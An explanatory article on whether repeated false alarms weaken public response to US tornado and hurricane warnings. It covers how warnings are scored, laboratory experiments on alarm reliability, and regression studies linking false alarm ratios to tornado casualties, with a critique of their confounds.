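# Field tests of the cry-wolf effect in tornado and hurricane warnings

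## How tornado and hurricane warnings are issued and scored

The cry-wolf effect, or false-alarm effect, is a fall in people's response to warnings because earlier warnings proved false. The name comes from Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours stopped coming when he shouted. Laboratory experiments suggest that people respond less to an alarm that has often been false, but it is harder to establish whether they do the same when a siren sounds in a real town. Researchers have studied this in the United States, where government forecasters often issue tornado and hurricane warnings and record how they turned out, but the results conflict. The answer matters to forecasters, who must decide how readily to warn. It may also matter for newer kinds of public warning, such as a warning that an AI system is pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

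Much of the disagreement turns on what counts as a warning and what counts as a false one, so the official rules come first.

### Who warns, and what they ask people to do

The National Weather Service, part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), issues tornado alerts in stages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025), the Storm Prediction Center, a national office, issues a tornado watch when conditions favour several tornadoes or a single intense one. A watch typically lasts six to eight hours, and the center aims to issue it at least two hours before the first tornado. A watch means people should stay alert and be ready to move.

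A tornado warning is more urgent and more local. One of the Weather Service's 122 forecast offices issues it when someone has sighted a tornado or radar indicates one. Sirens, television, radio and mobile phones carry it to the public. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) explains that the official advice is to shelter immediately where you are, except that people in cars or mobile homes should shelter elsewhere. Researchers call these steps protective action, and some also count looking for more information.

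Hurricanes move more slowly than tornadoes, and the National Hurricane Center, another arm of the Weather Service, warns of them earlier. It issues a hurricane watch about 48 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds to arrive, and a hurricane warning about 36 hours before. A warning means that the center expects hurricane conditions in the area. The center also asks residents to finish their preparations and to leave if officials tell them to. Governors, mayors and county officials, not the center, order evacuations, under laws that vary by state. These orders require people to leave home for a day or more, a far greater burden than spending twenty minutes in a basement during a tornado warning.

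This division of labour makes a false hurricane alarm harder to define than a false tornado alarm. The center grades its forecasts every year. Its 2025 North Atlantic track forecasts were more accurate than the 2020–2024 average at every lead time, according to the summary in CIRA's *New Publication* (2026), a notice from a research institute at Colorado State University. But an accurate track forecast doesn't show whether a county needed to evacuate, or whether the families who left thought afterwards that they had been right to go. Anyone studying evacuations has to choose a definition of a false alarm, while the Weather Service already has one for tornadoes.

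### Four possible outcomes

Scoring tornado warnings after they expire involves checking whether a tornado occurred and whether a warning was in force. The four combinations make a two-by-two table. The invented numbers below are for a forecast office that watches 1,000 storms over several years.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit: 10 | False alarm: 30 |
| **No warning** | Miss: 4 | All clear: 956 |

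Two official scores come out of this table. The false alarm ratio (FAR) is the share of warnings that proved false, and the probability of detection (POD) is the share of tornadoes that had a warning:

FAR = false alarms / (hits + false alarms) = 30 / 40 = 75%

POD = hits / (hits + misses) = 10 / 14 ≈ 71%

A third quantity has a confusingly similar name. The false alarm *rate* divides the same 30 false alarms by all the occasions on which no tornado came:

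False alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + all clears) = 30 / 986 ≈ 3%

So the same office has a false alarm ratio of 75% and a false alarm rate of 3%. It correctly issued no warning for about 97% of the harmless storms, but the cry-wolf effect is a claim about the ratio, because residents notice only the warnings they receive. Here they received 40, of which 30 were false alarms.

Even official documents confuse the false alarm ratio with the false alarm rate. *NOAA's NWS National Performance Measures*, a National Weather Service table of goals and results, lists 79% for fiscal 2006 under the heading "False Alarm Rate". The figure is the ratio, meaning that about four-fifths of tornado warnings were false alarms. A rate of 79% would mean that forecasters had issued warnings on about four-fifths of all the occasions without a tornado.

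### What the Weather Service counts as a false alarm

*Verification* (2011), the National Weather Service's scoring manual, defines a tornado warning as verified if *Storm Data*, the official record of storm events, lists a confirmed tornado inside the warned area while the warning was in force. Any other tornado warning is "unverified," the official term for a false alarm. Since October 2007, the warned area has been a polygon around the threatened ground. Before then, it was the whole county.

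A tornado warning can count as a false alarm because no tornado forms, because the tornado touches down just outside the warning polygon or a few minutes after the warning expires, or because nobody confirms the tornado. The statistics rely on reports from weather spotters and surveys of damage, according to NOAA's *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes* (2024), a page on the Commerce Department's public dashboard. A brief tornado that crosses empty rangeland at night may produce neither spotter reports nor damage to survey, so a correct warning for it would count as a false alarm.

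The national tornado scores use a tornado-specific method, under which a tornado warning remains unverified if the storm produces only damaging straight-line wind. The manual also has a looser method, which pools tornadoes with severe thunderstorms and would count that warning as a success.

The rules can also make a warning look more successful than it was. Stumpf and Smith point out in *New Warning Verification Techniques for FACETs* that a single report inside a very large polygon makes the whole warning a hit, even if most of the warned area saw nothing. To someone who sheltered in a quiet part of that polygon, the official hit felt like a false alarm. A person just outside another polygon who watches a funnel cross the next field has had a close call, but the warning may be recorded as a false alarm. Trainor and colleagues found that residents' own definitions of "false alarm" vary widely.

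Warnings go out through every available channel, but Trainor and colleagues note that there is no mechanism, official or informal, for telling the public afterwards that a warning was false, or why. The Weather Service also does not actively publicize its yearly false alarm ratios. People instead judge how good the warnings are from the weather they see and what others say about it. This seriously complicates the cry-wolf hypothesis, because recorded false alarms can weaken people's response only if people notice them.

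### Detection and lead time

Since 2007 the Weather Service has calculated POD in more detail than the textbook formula above. It assumes that each tornado moved in a straight line at constant speed, estimates its position minute by minute, and checks whether each position was inside a warning in force at the time. In the manual's example, a tornado lasts from 1:00 to 1:05, which gives six positions. If the first two are inside the warning polygon and the other four are outside, the tornado counts as 33.3% warned. The national POD is the average of these percentages over all tornadoes. FAR is still based on a simple count of warnings, so the two scores no longer come from exactly the same table of counts.

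Lead time is the time between the issue of a warning and the arrival of the hazard. The official figure is also an average over the minutes of a tornado's life, with a zero for every minute without a warning, so it can be positive even when the warning comes after touchdown. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commerce Department's inspector general, describes a tornado near Dallas in December 2022 that stayed on the ground for 16 minutes. The warning came seven minutes after touchdown, so people at the start of the track had no notice, but the official lead time was 2.65 minutes because people further along had some.

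### The current scores

The usual summary is that about three in four tornado warnings are false. Trainor and colleagues gave 74% for the five years before their study, and *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), a survey study of the southeastern states, gives 75%. The share was already similar in the early 2000s. The National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President’s Budget* (2006) gives 76% for fiscal 2003, 74% for 2004 and 77% for 2005. The agency's goals were 70% for 2004 and 73% for 2005, and it missed both by four percentage points.

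The Weather Service has since done better against its false alarm ratio (FAR) goal, now 71% or less. Bewley and colleagues found that it met the goal in nine of the twelve years after fiscal 2010, so the recent ratio is probably slightly below three in four. Over the same period, the agency kept missing its other two goals, a probability of detection (POD) of at least 72% and a lead time of at least 13 minutes. NOAA's dashboard page *Severe weather warnings tornadoes* lists yearly POD values that include 57%, 58% and 61%.

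The evaluation's data stop at fiscal 2022, so its scores can't be reliably applied to 2025 or 2026. Graham (2026), the director of the Weather Service, reported 3,014 tornado warnings for 2025. If the false alarm ratio was exactly at the 71% goal, about 2,140 of them were false.

Forecasters accept so many false alarms partly because a missed tornado can kill people. The scoring manual quotes international guidance that deliberately over-forecasting a rare event may be justified when a miss would have serious consequences, even if it leads to many false alarms. In explaining why it was missing its fiscal 2005 target for false alarms, the National Weather Service cited a strong statistical relationship between detection and false alarms. With the technology of the time, catching more tornadoes meant issuing more false alarms. The agency added that emergency managers and the media had called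 a higher false alarm ratio "tolerable" if it came with longer lead times and better detection.

The trade-off seems to have reversed after 2011, a year of destructive tornadoes including the one in Joplin, Missouri. Detection fell and the false alarm ratio improved slightly. Bewley and colleagues could not determine the cause, but they cite Brooks and Correia's suggestion, in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018), that forecasters had raised their threshold for warning to reduce false alarms. This may have been worthwhile if the cry-wolf effect is strong, since people would take the remaining warnings more seriously. Otherwise, the public got more unwarned tornadoes and little benefit.

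National averages also mask substantial differences between forecast offices. Between 2017 and 2022, offices differed on all three scores even where tornadoes were about equally common, and Bewley and colleagues could not say why. Researchers can use these differences to ask whether people respond less to warnings in places that have had many more false alarms.

### How a county gets its own false alarm ratio

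That comparison is usually made by county. A county's FAR is the share of tornado warnings covering it in a given period that were not verified. The necessary records are in the Weather Service's web archive, Stats on Demand, which MacAloney describes in *NWS Warning Product Verification Methodology*. It has tornado data from 1986 onward and includes reports for single counties.

A county's false-alarm ratio depends partly on how warnings are scored. Before October 2007, each county named in a warning counted as a separate warning. If an office warned three adjoining counties and a tornado struck one of them, the archive recorded one hit and two false alarms. Under the polygon system, the same storm could produce one warning and one hit. The polygons also don't follow county lines, and the 2011 manual lists forecast offices and regions, but not counties, among the areas for which staff can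 request storm-based scores. A researcher working with later warnings therefore has to decide which polygons belong to which county, and whether a tornado in the neighbouring county verifies a polygon that straddles the border. Careful researchers could decide differently and get different ratios for the same county.

A worse problem is that many counties get too few warnings in a year to give a reliable false-alarm rate. The United States has a little over 3,100 counties, so the 3,014 warnings of 2025 average roughly one per county, and they cluster where tornadoes are common. If every warning had a 75% chance of being false, a county with two warnings would have a false-alarm rate of 100% about 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75), 50% about 38% of the time, and 0% about 6% of the time. These counties would look very different in a data set, even though their forecasters are assumed to be equally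 good. With 40 warnings, the chance of a 100% rate drops to about one in 100,000, and most counties would fall between roughly 61% and 89%. Real warnings come in bunches, with several on one stormy afternoon, so actual rates probably vary more than this.

Noise of this kind tends to hide a cry-wolf effect. If many of the counties with extreme ratios got them by chance over a handful of warnings, comparing high-ratio and low-ratio counties will understate any real difference. Using a longer period or a larger area makes the ratio more stable, but also less representative of what any one resident has experienced, since people move and forget old storms.

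A test of the cry-wolf effect needs both a record of past false alarms and a measure of how people responded to later warnings, such as sheltering, evacuation or at least casualties. The archive contains only the first, and Bewley and colleagues found that the Weather Service has no data on how the public responds to its messages. Without response data, a high false alarm ratio shows only that many warnings were false. Response data would not be enough on its own either, because people ignore warnings for many reasons besides past false alarms.

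## Laboratory experiments and what they predict for real warnings

In a laboratory, an experimenter can set how many alarms are false and record how each person responds to every one. False alarms weaken people's responses in these experiments, but the size of the effect varies widely. A large effect should be visible in casualty records, while a small one could easily go undetected.

### Threats that never arrived

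Modern research on the cry-wolf effect relies heavily on *Cry Wolf* (1984), a book by Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa who studied stress. He told participants to expect a painful shock and then cancelled it. According to *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, a Nautilus article on faulty disaster warnings, he found that every false alarm made the warnings less credible.

In some experiments participants could also protect themselves. Three warnings, labelled A, B and C, came before the shock, and participants had three minutes to act. Most of those who acted did so as soon as Warning A began. Breznitz thought the timing of this decision might explain how fear and protective behaviour were related, so in his next experiment he used the instructions to change how long people had to decide.

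He had good reason to treat fear and protection separately. Someone who no longer panics at a siren may still go down to the basement, so a survey showing that residents feel calmer about warnings doesn't show that they have stopped sheltering. His procedure also probably favours a strong effect, because participants knew for certain that the alarm was false once he had cancelled the shock, while residents often have to guess whether a tornado warning was false.

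### Answering one alarm in four

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured the effect in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. They gave 138 undergraduates a task that demanded concentration and quick hands, and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The alarms had three levels of urgency, each with its own coloured light and airliner cockpit sound.

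About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, a pattern called probability matching. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered about a quarter of all alarms. Most of the other 10% answered either all of the alarms or none. Bliss (1993) reported in his dissertation on the same research, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect on Alarm Responses*, that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates, but only modestly.

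Matching is an odd policy for avoiding losses. Suppose a quarter of alarms are true, answering an alarm costs $1, and ignoring a true one costs $10. Always answering costs $1 per alarm, while never answering costs $2.50 on average. A matcher answers a quarter of the alarms and ignores the rest, which costs about $2.13 per alarm on average. As long as the stakes stay the same and nothing distinguishes one alarm from another, mixing the two policies can't do better than following the better one every time.

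People match probabilities even with money at stake. The experiments in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* ruled out one explanation, that people are looking for a pattern in the outcomes, because matching persisted when there was no pattern they could find or exploit. After reading a description of the strategy of always choosing the likelier option, many matchers agreed that it was better. Matchers also scored lower on the cognitive reflection test, a short quiz that measures how readily people override a wrong first answer.

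Matching seems to be a quick, intuitive habit that people can drop when they stop to think. A student responding to cockpit alarms in the middle of another task has little chance to think. A family with ten minutes' notice of a tornado has more time and a much stronger reason to do so, so the effect Bliss found is probably weaker for real warnings.

### Salting the roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, ran an experiment on false alarms in weather forecasts. Later authors cite it on both sides of the argument. The fullest account is in LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014).

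Participants played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 winter nights they saw a forecast of the low temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty. Salting was worth the money whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20% (1,000 / 5,000). A computerized decision aid also advised them each night whether to salt.

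In an earlier version of LeClerc's task, 25 of the aid's 42 recommendations to salt were false alarms, and participants followed its advice for an average of only three nights before abandoning it. In the new experiment, he varied how cautious the aid was. It recommended salt when the chance of freezing was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. A higher threshold produced fewer false alarms but missed more freezes. All groups faced the same 18 freezing nights.

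Half of the participants with an aid also saw the probability of freezing. A control group saw only the forecast temperature. The participants were 388 psychology students at the University of Washington, and LeClerc analysed data from 354 of them. He excluded students whose temperature estimates were far from everyone else's. He also excluded those who salted every night, assuming they were playing safe for the minimum cash prize. The second exclusion is a little awkward in a study of false alarms because it removes people who responded every time.

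The table combines participants who saw the probability with those who didn't. The numbers of missed freezes follow from the other counts. LeClerc calls the fifth column a false alarm rate, but it is the false alarm ratio.

| Aid recommends salt at | Alarms in 60 nights | False alarms | Missed freezes | FAR | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 56 | 38 | 0 | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
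| 20% chance | 45 | 29 | 2 | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% chance | 30 | 18 | 6 | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% chance | 15 | 8 | 11 | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust rose as the false alarm ratio fell, consistent with the cry-wolf effect, but by less than half a point on a six-point scale. Nobody's trust was high to begin with.

Compliance did not show the same pattern as trust. A compliance score of 1.00 means that participants agreed with the advice no more often than people who had never seen it. The groups with false alarm rates of 64% and 60% complied significantly more than the group at 68%, which is a cry-wolf effect. But the group with the fewest false alarms complied least. LeClerc suggests that the 11 missed freezes made them less willing to follow the advice.

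Another possible reason is that the 40% aid gave bad advice. On 30 of the 60 nights, it advised against salting when salting was worth the money. Following it exactly would have cost $70,000, compared with $55,000 for the 20% aid. Participants who salted anyway were right to, but the compliance score counts that as disobedience. The 10% aid's score has the same problem to a lesser degree, because that aid recommended salting on 11 nights when it wasn't worth the money.

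The experiment also tested a proposal that forecasters could win back the public's attention by raising their threshold for warning. US tornado forecasters may have done something like this after 2011. Among participants who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change trust, compliance or decision quality. Showing people the probability of freezing worked better. At the 20% threshold, it raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20, improved decisions and may have raised trust slightly.

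Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, cite this experiment for opposite conclusions: that many false alarms reduce compliance, and that cutting false alarms while allowing more misses also reduces it. The data show both effects. The experiment can't isolate the effect of false alarms, because the number of alarms and the number of misses changed along with them. Its false-alarm ratios, 53% to 68%, are also all below the roughly 75% typical of US tornado warnings.

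### Ten seasons of forecasts

Hembach-Stunden and colleagues studied false alarms and misses separately. They recruited 2,000 UK residents online in July 2020 and gave each of them 500 points, worth £5, at the start of each of ten imaginary seasons. Participants lost all 500 points in an extreme season unless they had bought protection. Before each season, they saw a forecast with a percentage chance of extreme conditions, and if the chance was 60% or more, the forecast came as a warning.

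Participants then named the most they would pay for protection. At the end, the computer picked one season to count for real money and drew a random price between 0 and 500 points. Anyone who had offered at least that price got protection and paid the price drawn, not their own offer, so participants gained nothing by naming more or less than protection was worth to them. Asking for an amount also let the researchers detect small drops in how seriously someone took a warning, which a yes-or-no choice would have missed.

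A third of the participants had an accurate forecasting system, a third had one that produced many false alarms, and a third had one that missed many extreme seasons. No participant knew in advance how accurate their system was. Over the first nine seasons, false alarms made up 13% of all forecasts in the accurate group and 48% in the false-alarm group. The false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that were false alarms, was about 25% in the first group and 58% in the second. In season ten everyone got accurate forecasts, so any difference between the groups came from their earlier experience.

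After a warning in season ten, the accurate group offered 330 points on average and the false-alarm group offered 305. The groups differed only in their history, so this is a cry-wolf effect, but a small one of about 8%, or a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individuals differ). Without a warning, both groups offered 170 points. A warning therefore still raised the false-alarm group's offers by about 80%, even after a run in which most of their warnings had been false.

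The percentage in the forecast mattered more than past false alarms did. People offered more when the stated chance was higher, and those who had experienced many false alarms were about as sensitive to it as anyone else. This may partly explain why the effect was so much weaker than in Bliss's experiment. A participant who reads that the chance is 80% this time can use that number as well as the system's record. Sirens don't give a percentage, so residents who rely on them might be more affected by past false alarms.

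Missed alarms made people more cautious. The group with many misses offered 349 points after a warning and 202 without one. This result may be compatible with LeClerc's suggestion that misses reduced compliance, although the two seem to conflict. A road manager who starts salting against the aid's advice after several missed freezes is being more cautious, but doing so lowers the compliance score.

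Early false alarms also did about as much damage as recent ones, which suggests that people don't quickly forget them. But the experiment took about ten minutes, so it is weak evidence about what a resident remembers after five years.

### What each result predicts outside the laboratory

Strict probability matching makes the boldest prediction. People would respond to a share of warnings equal to the share that prove true:

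response rate = 1 − FAR

With the 75% false alarm ratio in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, people would respond to about 25% of tornado warnings. Because they can't tell in advance which warnings are true, they would also ignore about three-quarters of the warnings that a real tornado followed. Response would vary widely between counties, from 40% of warnings where the ratio is 60% to 10% where it is 90%.

Under a weaker effect, response would also fall steadily as the false alarm ratio rises, but much more gently. In Hembach-Stunden's experiment, a rise of about 32 percentage points in the ratio reduced the points offered for protection by 8%, or a little over 2% for every ten percentage points. Offering points for protection is different from taking shelter, so this result indicates only the order of magnitude of the effect on responses to real warnings.

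Either effect should increase casualties. If a share *r* of people in a tornado's path take shelter, and sheltering removes a share *e* of their risk, casualties are proportional to

1 − *e* × *r*

The table below assumes that sheltering removes 80% of the risk. For the weaker effect and for no effect, it also assumes that 60% of people shelter in a county with a ratio of 60%. Both assumptions are invented to illustrate how the three cases would differ.

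| | Shelter at 60% FAR | Shelter at 75% FAR | Shelter at 90% FAR | Extra casualties at 90% FAR compared with 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict matching | 40% | 25% | 10% | 35% |
| Weaker effect | 60% | 58% | 56% | 6% |
| No effect | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0% |

A few decades of records should reveal a 35% difference between counties, but probably not a 6% difference, because a handful of violent tornadoes cause so many of the deaths that chance could hide it. Finding no extra casualties would therefore be strong evidence against matching but very little evidence against the weaker effect.

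The extra casualties should also come from tornadoes that had a warning. If counties with high false-alarm ratios suffer just as many extra casualties from tornadoes that had no warning, the cause is something else about those counties, such as flimsier housing. A researcher also has to allow for the trade-off with detection, since an office's extra detections could prevent as many deaths as its extra false alarms cause.

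Surveys and observations of behaviour offer a more direct test. Under strict matching, about a quarter of residents should shelter during a typical warning, and noticeably fewer where false alarms are more common. Under the weaker effect, other factors would cause most of the variation in sheltering, and only a large survey would detect the decline. Researchers can't tell from a single warning whether individuals are matching. If 25% of a town shelters, each resident might be responding to one warning in four, or a quarter of the town might respond every time while everyone else never does. To distinguish these, researchers would have to follow the same people over several warnings.

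People may also respond late instead of not at all. LeClerc cites earlier experiments in which people responded more slowly to less reliable alarms. Most surveys would count a resident who spends five minutes checking the sky before sheltering as having responded, even though the delay could leave too little time to reach shelter.

For hurricanes, the natural comparison is between one evacuation and the next. If one in four of a household's past evacuations was necessary, strict matching predicts that it would leave about one time in four from then on, and that each further false alarm would make it less likely to leave. Under the weaker effect, evacuation rates would drop by a few percentage points, which would be hard to detect when one storm is much stronger than the last.

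People who weigh costs sensibly would show another pattern, responding until the chance that a warning is true fell below the cost of responding divided by the loss it prevents, as with the 20% rule for salting roads. Sheltering from a tornado takes only twenty minutes in a basement, so they should keep doing it even at a very high false alarm ratio. Evacuating takes much more time and money, so false alarms should reduce their hurricane evacuations before their tornado sheltering.

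All of these predictions depend on people knowing roughly how often warnings are false. The laboratory participants knew this because they saw the outcome of every alarm. Residents respond to their perceived FAR, their own estimate of how often local warnings are false. If that estimate is only weakly related to the county's official ratio, a comparison of counties could find no effect even if every resident were matching perfectly.

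## Tornado casualty records

The National Weather Service's warning archive and the official casualty records both cover the years since 1986, so researchers can check whether tornadoes hurt more people in places that have had more false alarms. Two research teams found that they do, but it is harder to show that this happens because people ignore warnings.

### Deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004

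There was still little evidence of the cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory when the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied it. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), they analysed US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio (FAR). When the ratio rose by one standard deviation, expected deaths rose by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

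Simmons and Sutter give ranges because they calculated the false-alarm ratio in several ways. They had to decide which past warnings could have influenced the people in a tornado's path. They used recent warnings from the same part of the country, since a national ratio would be the same for everyone at any one time and would leave no places to compare. They defined the area as either a forecast office's territory or a television market, and the period as one or two years. Television markets are a sensible choice because people who watch the same stations hear about the same warnings. The effect appeared under all of these definitions.

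Sutter and Simmons (2010) described their method more fully in a book chapter, *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*. For each tornado, they calculated the false-alarm ratio from all warnings in the same state during the previous 12 months. They studied 20,605 tornadoes, counting any that crossed a state line once for each state.

Casualties are awkward to analyse because most tornadoes hurt nobody. About 98% of these tornadoes killed no one and 91% injured no one, while just 41 of them caused half of all the deaths. For deaths, Sutter and Simmons used a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of rare events. It gives the probability that a tornado kills exactly *y* people as

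Prob(Y = y) = e^(−λ) × λ^y / y!

Here λ is the number of deaths expected from a tornado of that kind. In the model, the logarithm of λ is a weighted sum of the tornado's characteristics, so each characteristic multiplies the expected deaths. A Poisson model assumes that the variance of the count equals its mean. Injury counts varied more than that, so Sutter and Simmons analysed them with a negative binomial model, which allows a larger variance.

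Other factors affect casualties far more than false alarms might. Sutter and Simmons estimate that an F5 tornado, the top of the Fujita damage scale, kills about 27,000 times as many people as an otherwise identical F0. An overnight tornado kills nearly 2.5 times as many as one in the early afternoon, and a February tornado over 14 times as many as one in July. They controlled for all of these factors, and for weekends, the length of the tornado's path and the warning's lead time. For the counties in the tornado's path, they controlled for population density, rural share, mobile homes, income, poverty, education, age, sex, race and commuting times. They also included a separate term for each year to account for nationwide changes such as the spread of the internet.

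With all this in the model, the coefficient on the false alarm ratio was 0.784 for deaths (standard error 0.353) and 0.702 for injuries (0.262). One standard deviation of the ratio was 0.117, or nearly 12 percentage points, so the effect of a rise that size is

deaths: exp(0.784 × 0.117) ≈ 1.10

injuries: exp(0.702 × 0.117) ≈ 1.09

That is 10% more deaths and 9% more injuries. Given the standard error, the true increase in deaths could be from about 1% to 19%. Both estimates fall below the ranges in the 2009 paper, so the size of the effect depends a lot on how one defines the ratio.

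The standard errors probably understate the uncertainty. All the tornadoes that hit a state in the same month have nearly the same false-alarm ratio, so the 20,605 tornadoes provide far fewer independent tests, and Sutter and Simmons don't mention adjusting for this. A few disasters in states that happened to have had many false alarms in the past year could account for much of the result on deaths. The result on injuries is more reliable, because 1,988 tornadoes injured someone and only 347 killed anyone.

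Simmons and Sutter (2009) also estimate that the fall in the national false-alarm ratio over the period reduced deaths by 4% to 11% and injuries by 4% to 13%. The ratio fell from about 79% before Doppler radar arrived in the 1990s to 74% in 2004. If that drop of about five points reduced deaths by that much, a ten-point rise would increase them by very roughly 10% to 25%. The 2010 coefficient implies an increase of about 8%.

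### Casualties from 1998 to 2017

In *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, Cho and Kurdzo (2019) of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory set out to put a dollar value on US weather radars, so they had to estimate how much casualties fall when warnings improve. They added deaths and injuries together because deaths alone were too rare to analyse reliably. They mapped the false alarm ratio on a fine grid and gave each tornado the average ratio along its path.

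Their model of the number of casualties, C, is

C ~ NegBin(μ, θ)

ln μ = α ln P + β ln S + γM + δF + εW + κ

where μ is the expected number of casualties. The table explains the terms, with standard errors in brackets for the two that matter most here.

| Term | Meaning | Coefficient, 1998–2017 | Coefficient, Oct 2007–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | People living in the tornado's path | 0.296 | 0.315 |
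| S | Energy of the tornado at ground level, per unit of area | 6.29 | 6.14 |
| M | Share of those people living in mobile homes, vans and similar | 1.48 | 1.31 |
| F | Average false alarm ratio along the path | 0.579 (0.159) | 0.622 (0.208) |
| W | 1 if the tornado had a warning, 0 if not | −0.815 (0.080) | −0.556 (0.118) |
| κ | Constant | −70.3 | −69.1 |

The remaining parameter, θ, determines how widely casualties vary around the expected number, μ. The variance is μ + μ²/θ, and θ is only 0.122. A tornado expected to hurt ten people therefore has a standard deviation of about 29, compared with about 3 in a Poisson model. This wide spread is realistic because a tornado can level one street and miss the next.

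Population and energy enter the model as logarithms, so doubling the number of people in the path raises expected casualties by about 23% (2^0.296). The coefficient on energy is large, but energy per unit of area only triples between a typical EF0 and a typical EF5 on the Enhanced Fujita scale, the successor to the Fujita scale. That tripling multiplies expected casualties by about 1,000. A warning cuts expected casualties by about 55%.

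For the false alarm ratio, a rise of ten percentage points multiplies expected casualties by

exp(0.579 × 0.10) = exp(0.0579) ≈ 1.06

or about 6% more, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. The period of storm-based warnings alone gives the same 6%. Its data are also part of the full data set, so this shows that the older county warnings aren't driving the result, but it isn't an independent replication.

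The coefficient implies 19% more casualties at a false-alarm ratio of 90% than at 60%. This estimate falls between the two increases in the earlier illustration, which were 35% under strict probability matching and 6% under the weaker effect, but both of those figures used invented sheltering rates.

If something other than the cry-wolf effect explains this coefficient, much of the estimated saving from faster radar scans may not exist. Cho and Kurdzo estimate that upgrading the existing radars to scan once a minute would save $114 million a year. Most of the saving would come from fewer false alarms, partly because people would waste less time sheltering but mainly because the model predicts fewer casualties.

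### Other possible explanations

If the cry-wolf effect explains these results, the extra casualties should come only from tornadoes that had a warning, but neither model is set up to test this. In Cho and Kurdzo's equation, a higher F raises expected casualties by the same percentage whether W is 1 or 0. Adding an F × W term would allow the percentage to differ between the two cases. Under the cry-wolf hypothesis, the coefficient on that term should be positive and δ should shrink towards zero.

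The test would be difficult even with the right term. Between 1998 and 2017, 95% of EF3 tornadoes and all 19 EF5 tornadoes had a warning, so the unwarned group consists mostly of weak tornadoes that hurt few people. Without that term, the false-alarm ratio could be a proxy for almost anything that makes a place dangerous in a tornado.

Brotzge, Erickson and Brooks (2011), in *A 5-yr Climatology of Tornado False Alarms*, found that the false alarm ratio varies with county size, population, distance from radar and time of day. The next table shows how well each model accounts for these and some other factors.

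| Possible distortion | Sutter and Simmons | Cho and Kurdzo |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day and season | Controlled | Not controlled |
| Population and mobile homes | Controlled by county | Controlled along the path |
| County size | Not controlled | Avoided in the storm-based period |
| Distance from radar | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Tornadoes nobody saw | Partly controlled | Partly controlled |
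| Ratio uses warnings from after the tornado | Avoided | Not avoided |
| Lasting differences between states | Only measured ones | Only measured ones |

Cho and Kurdzo knew that season and time of day predict casualties, but left them out because their cost model didn't need them. If warnings are false more often at night, places with many night-time storms would have both a high false alarm ratio and high casualties, even if everyone there took warnings seriously. Sutter and Simmons controlled for the hour and month and still found an effect, so the timing of storms can't be the whole explanation.

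Warnings used to cover whole counties, so the smaller the county, the more easily a tornado could miss it and make its warning a false alarm. The typical county that a tornado struck covered about 1,000 square miles, while the average tornado damaged 0.3 square miles. Storm-based warnings don't follow county lines, and the coefficient was just as large after they were introduced, so county size probably isn't responsible either.

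The effect of distance from radar is harder to determine. In Cho and Kurdzo's data for the storm-based period, the ratio rises from about 67% beside a radar to about 76% about 200 kilometres away. Brotzge and colleagues had earlier found a roughly constant ratio out to about 150 kilometres and a lower one beyond that. People far from a radar may also get later warnings, but W doesn't reflect this because a warning issued after touchdown counts the same as one issued 20 minutes before. Remote places are often far from hospitals too, which could turn injuries into deaths. That might affect the estimates for deaths alone, but it wouldn't change Cho and Kurdzo's combined count.

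Unseen tornadoes are a bigger worry because they distort both the false-alarm ratio and the number of casualties per tornado. Suppose two counties each had 40 warnings, ten of which were followed by tornadoes, and two people were injured in each county. In the first county, all ten tornadoes were confirmed, so the recorded false-alarm ratio is 75%, with 0.2 casualties per tornado. The second county has fewer people, and nobody noticed four tornadoes that did no harm. With only six tornadoes on record, its ratio is 85%, with 0.33 casualties per tornado. A false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher would seem to have raised casualties per tornado by two-thirds, even though people in both counties behaved the same way.

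The example exaggerates the distortion. Controlling for tornado strength should remove some of it, because the tornadoes that nobody sees are mostly weak. Sutter and Simmons also controlled for how rural the area was. But the estimated effect, 6% per ten points, is small enough that a little remaining distortion could account for much of it.

Cho and Kurdzo measured false alarms and casualties over the same years, which causes another problem. Suppose an unwarned tornado kills several people in 2009, and the local forecast office becomes quicker to warn for years afterwards. The area's false alarm ratio rises, and the model links the 2009 deaths to false alarms that hadn't happened yet. Using the same years can also hide a cry-wolf effect. If an area has three false alarms and then a correct warning for a deadly tornado, its ratio is 75%, even though all the earlier warnings residents had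 experienced were false. Brotzge and colleagues also found fewer false alarms on days with large tornado outbreaks, so the deadliest days tend to lower the ratio in the places they hit, which would also hide the effect. Sutter and Simmons avoided the problem by using only warnings from before each tornado.

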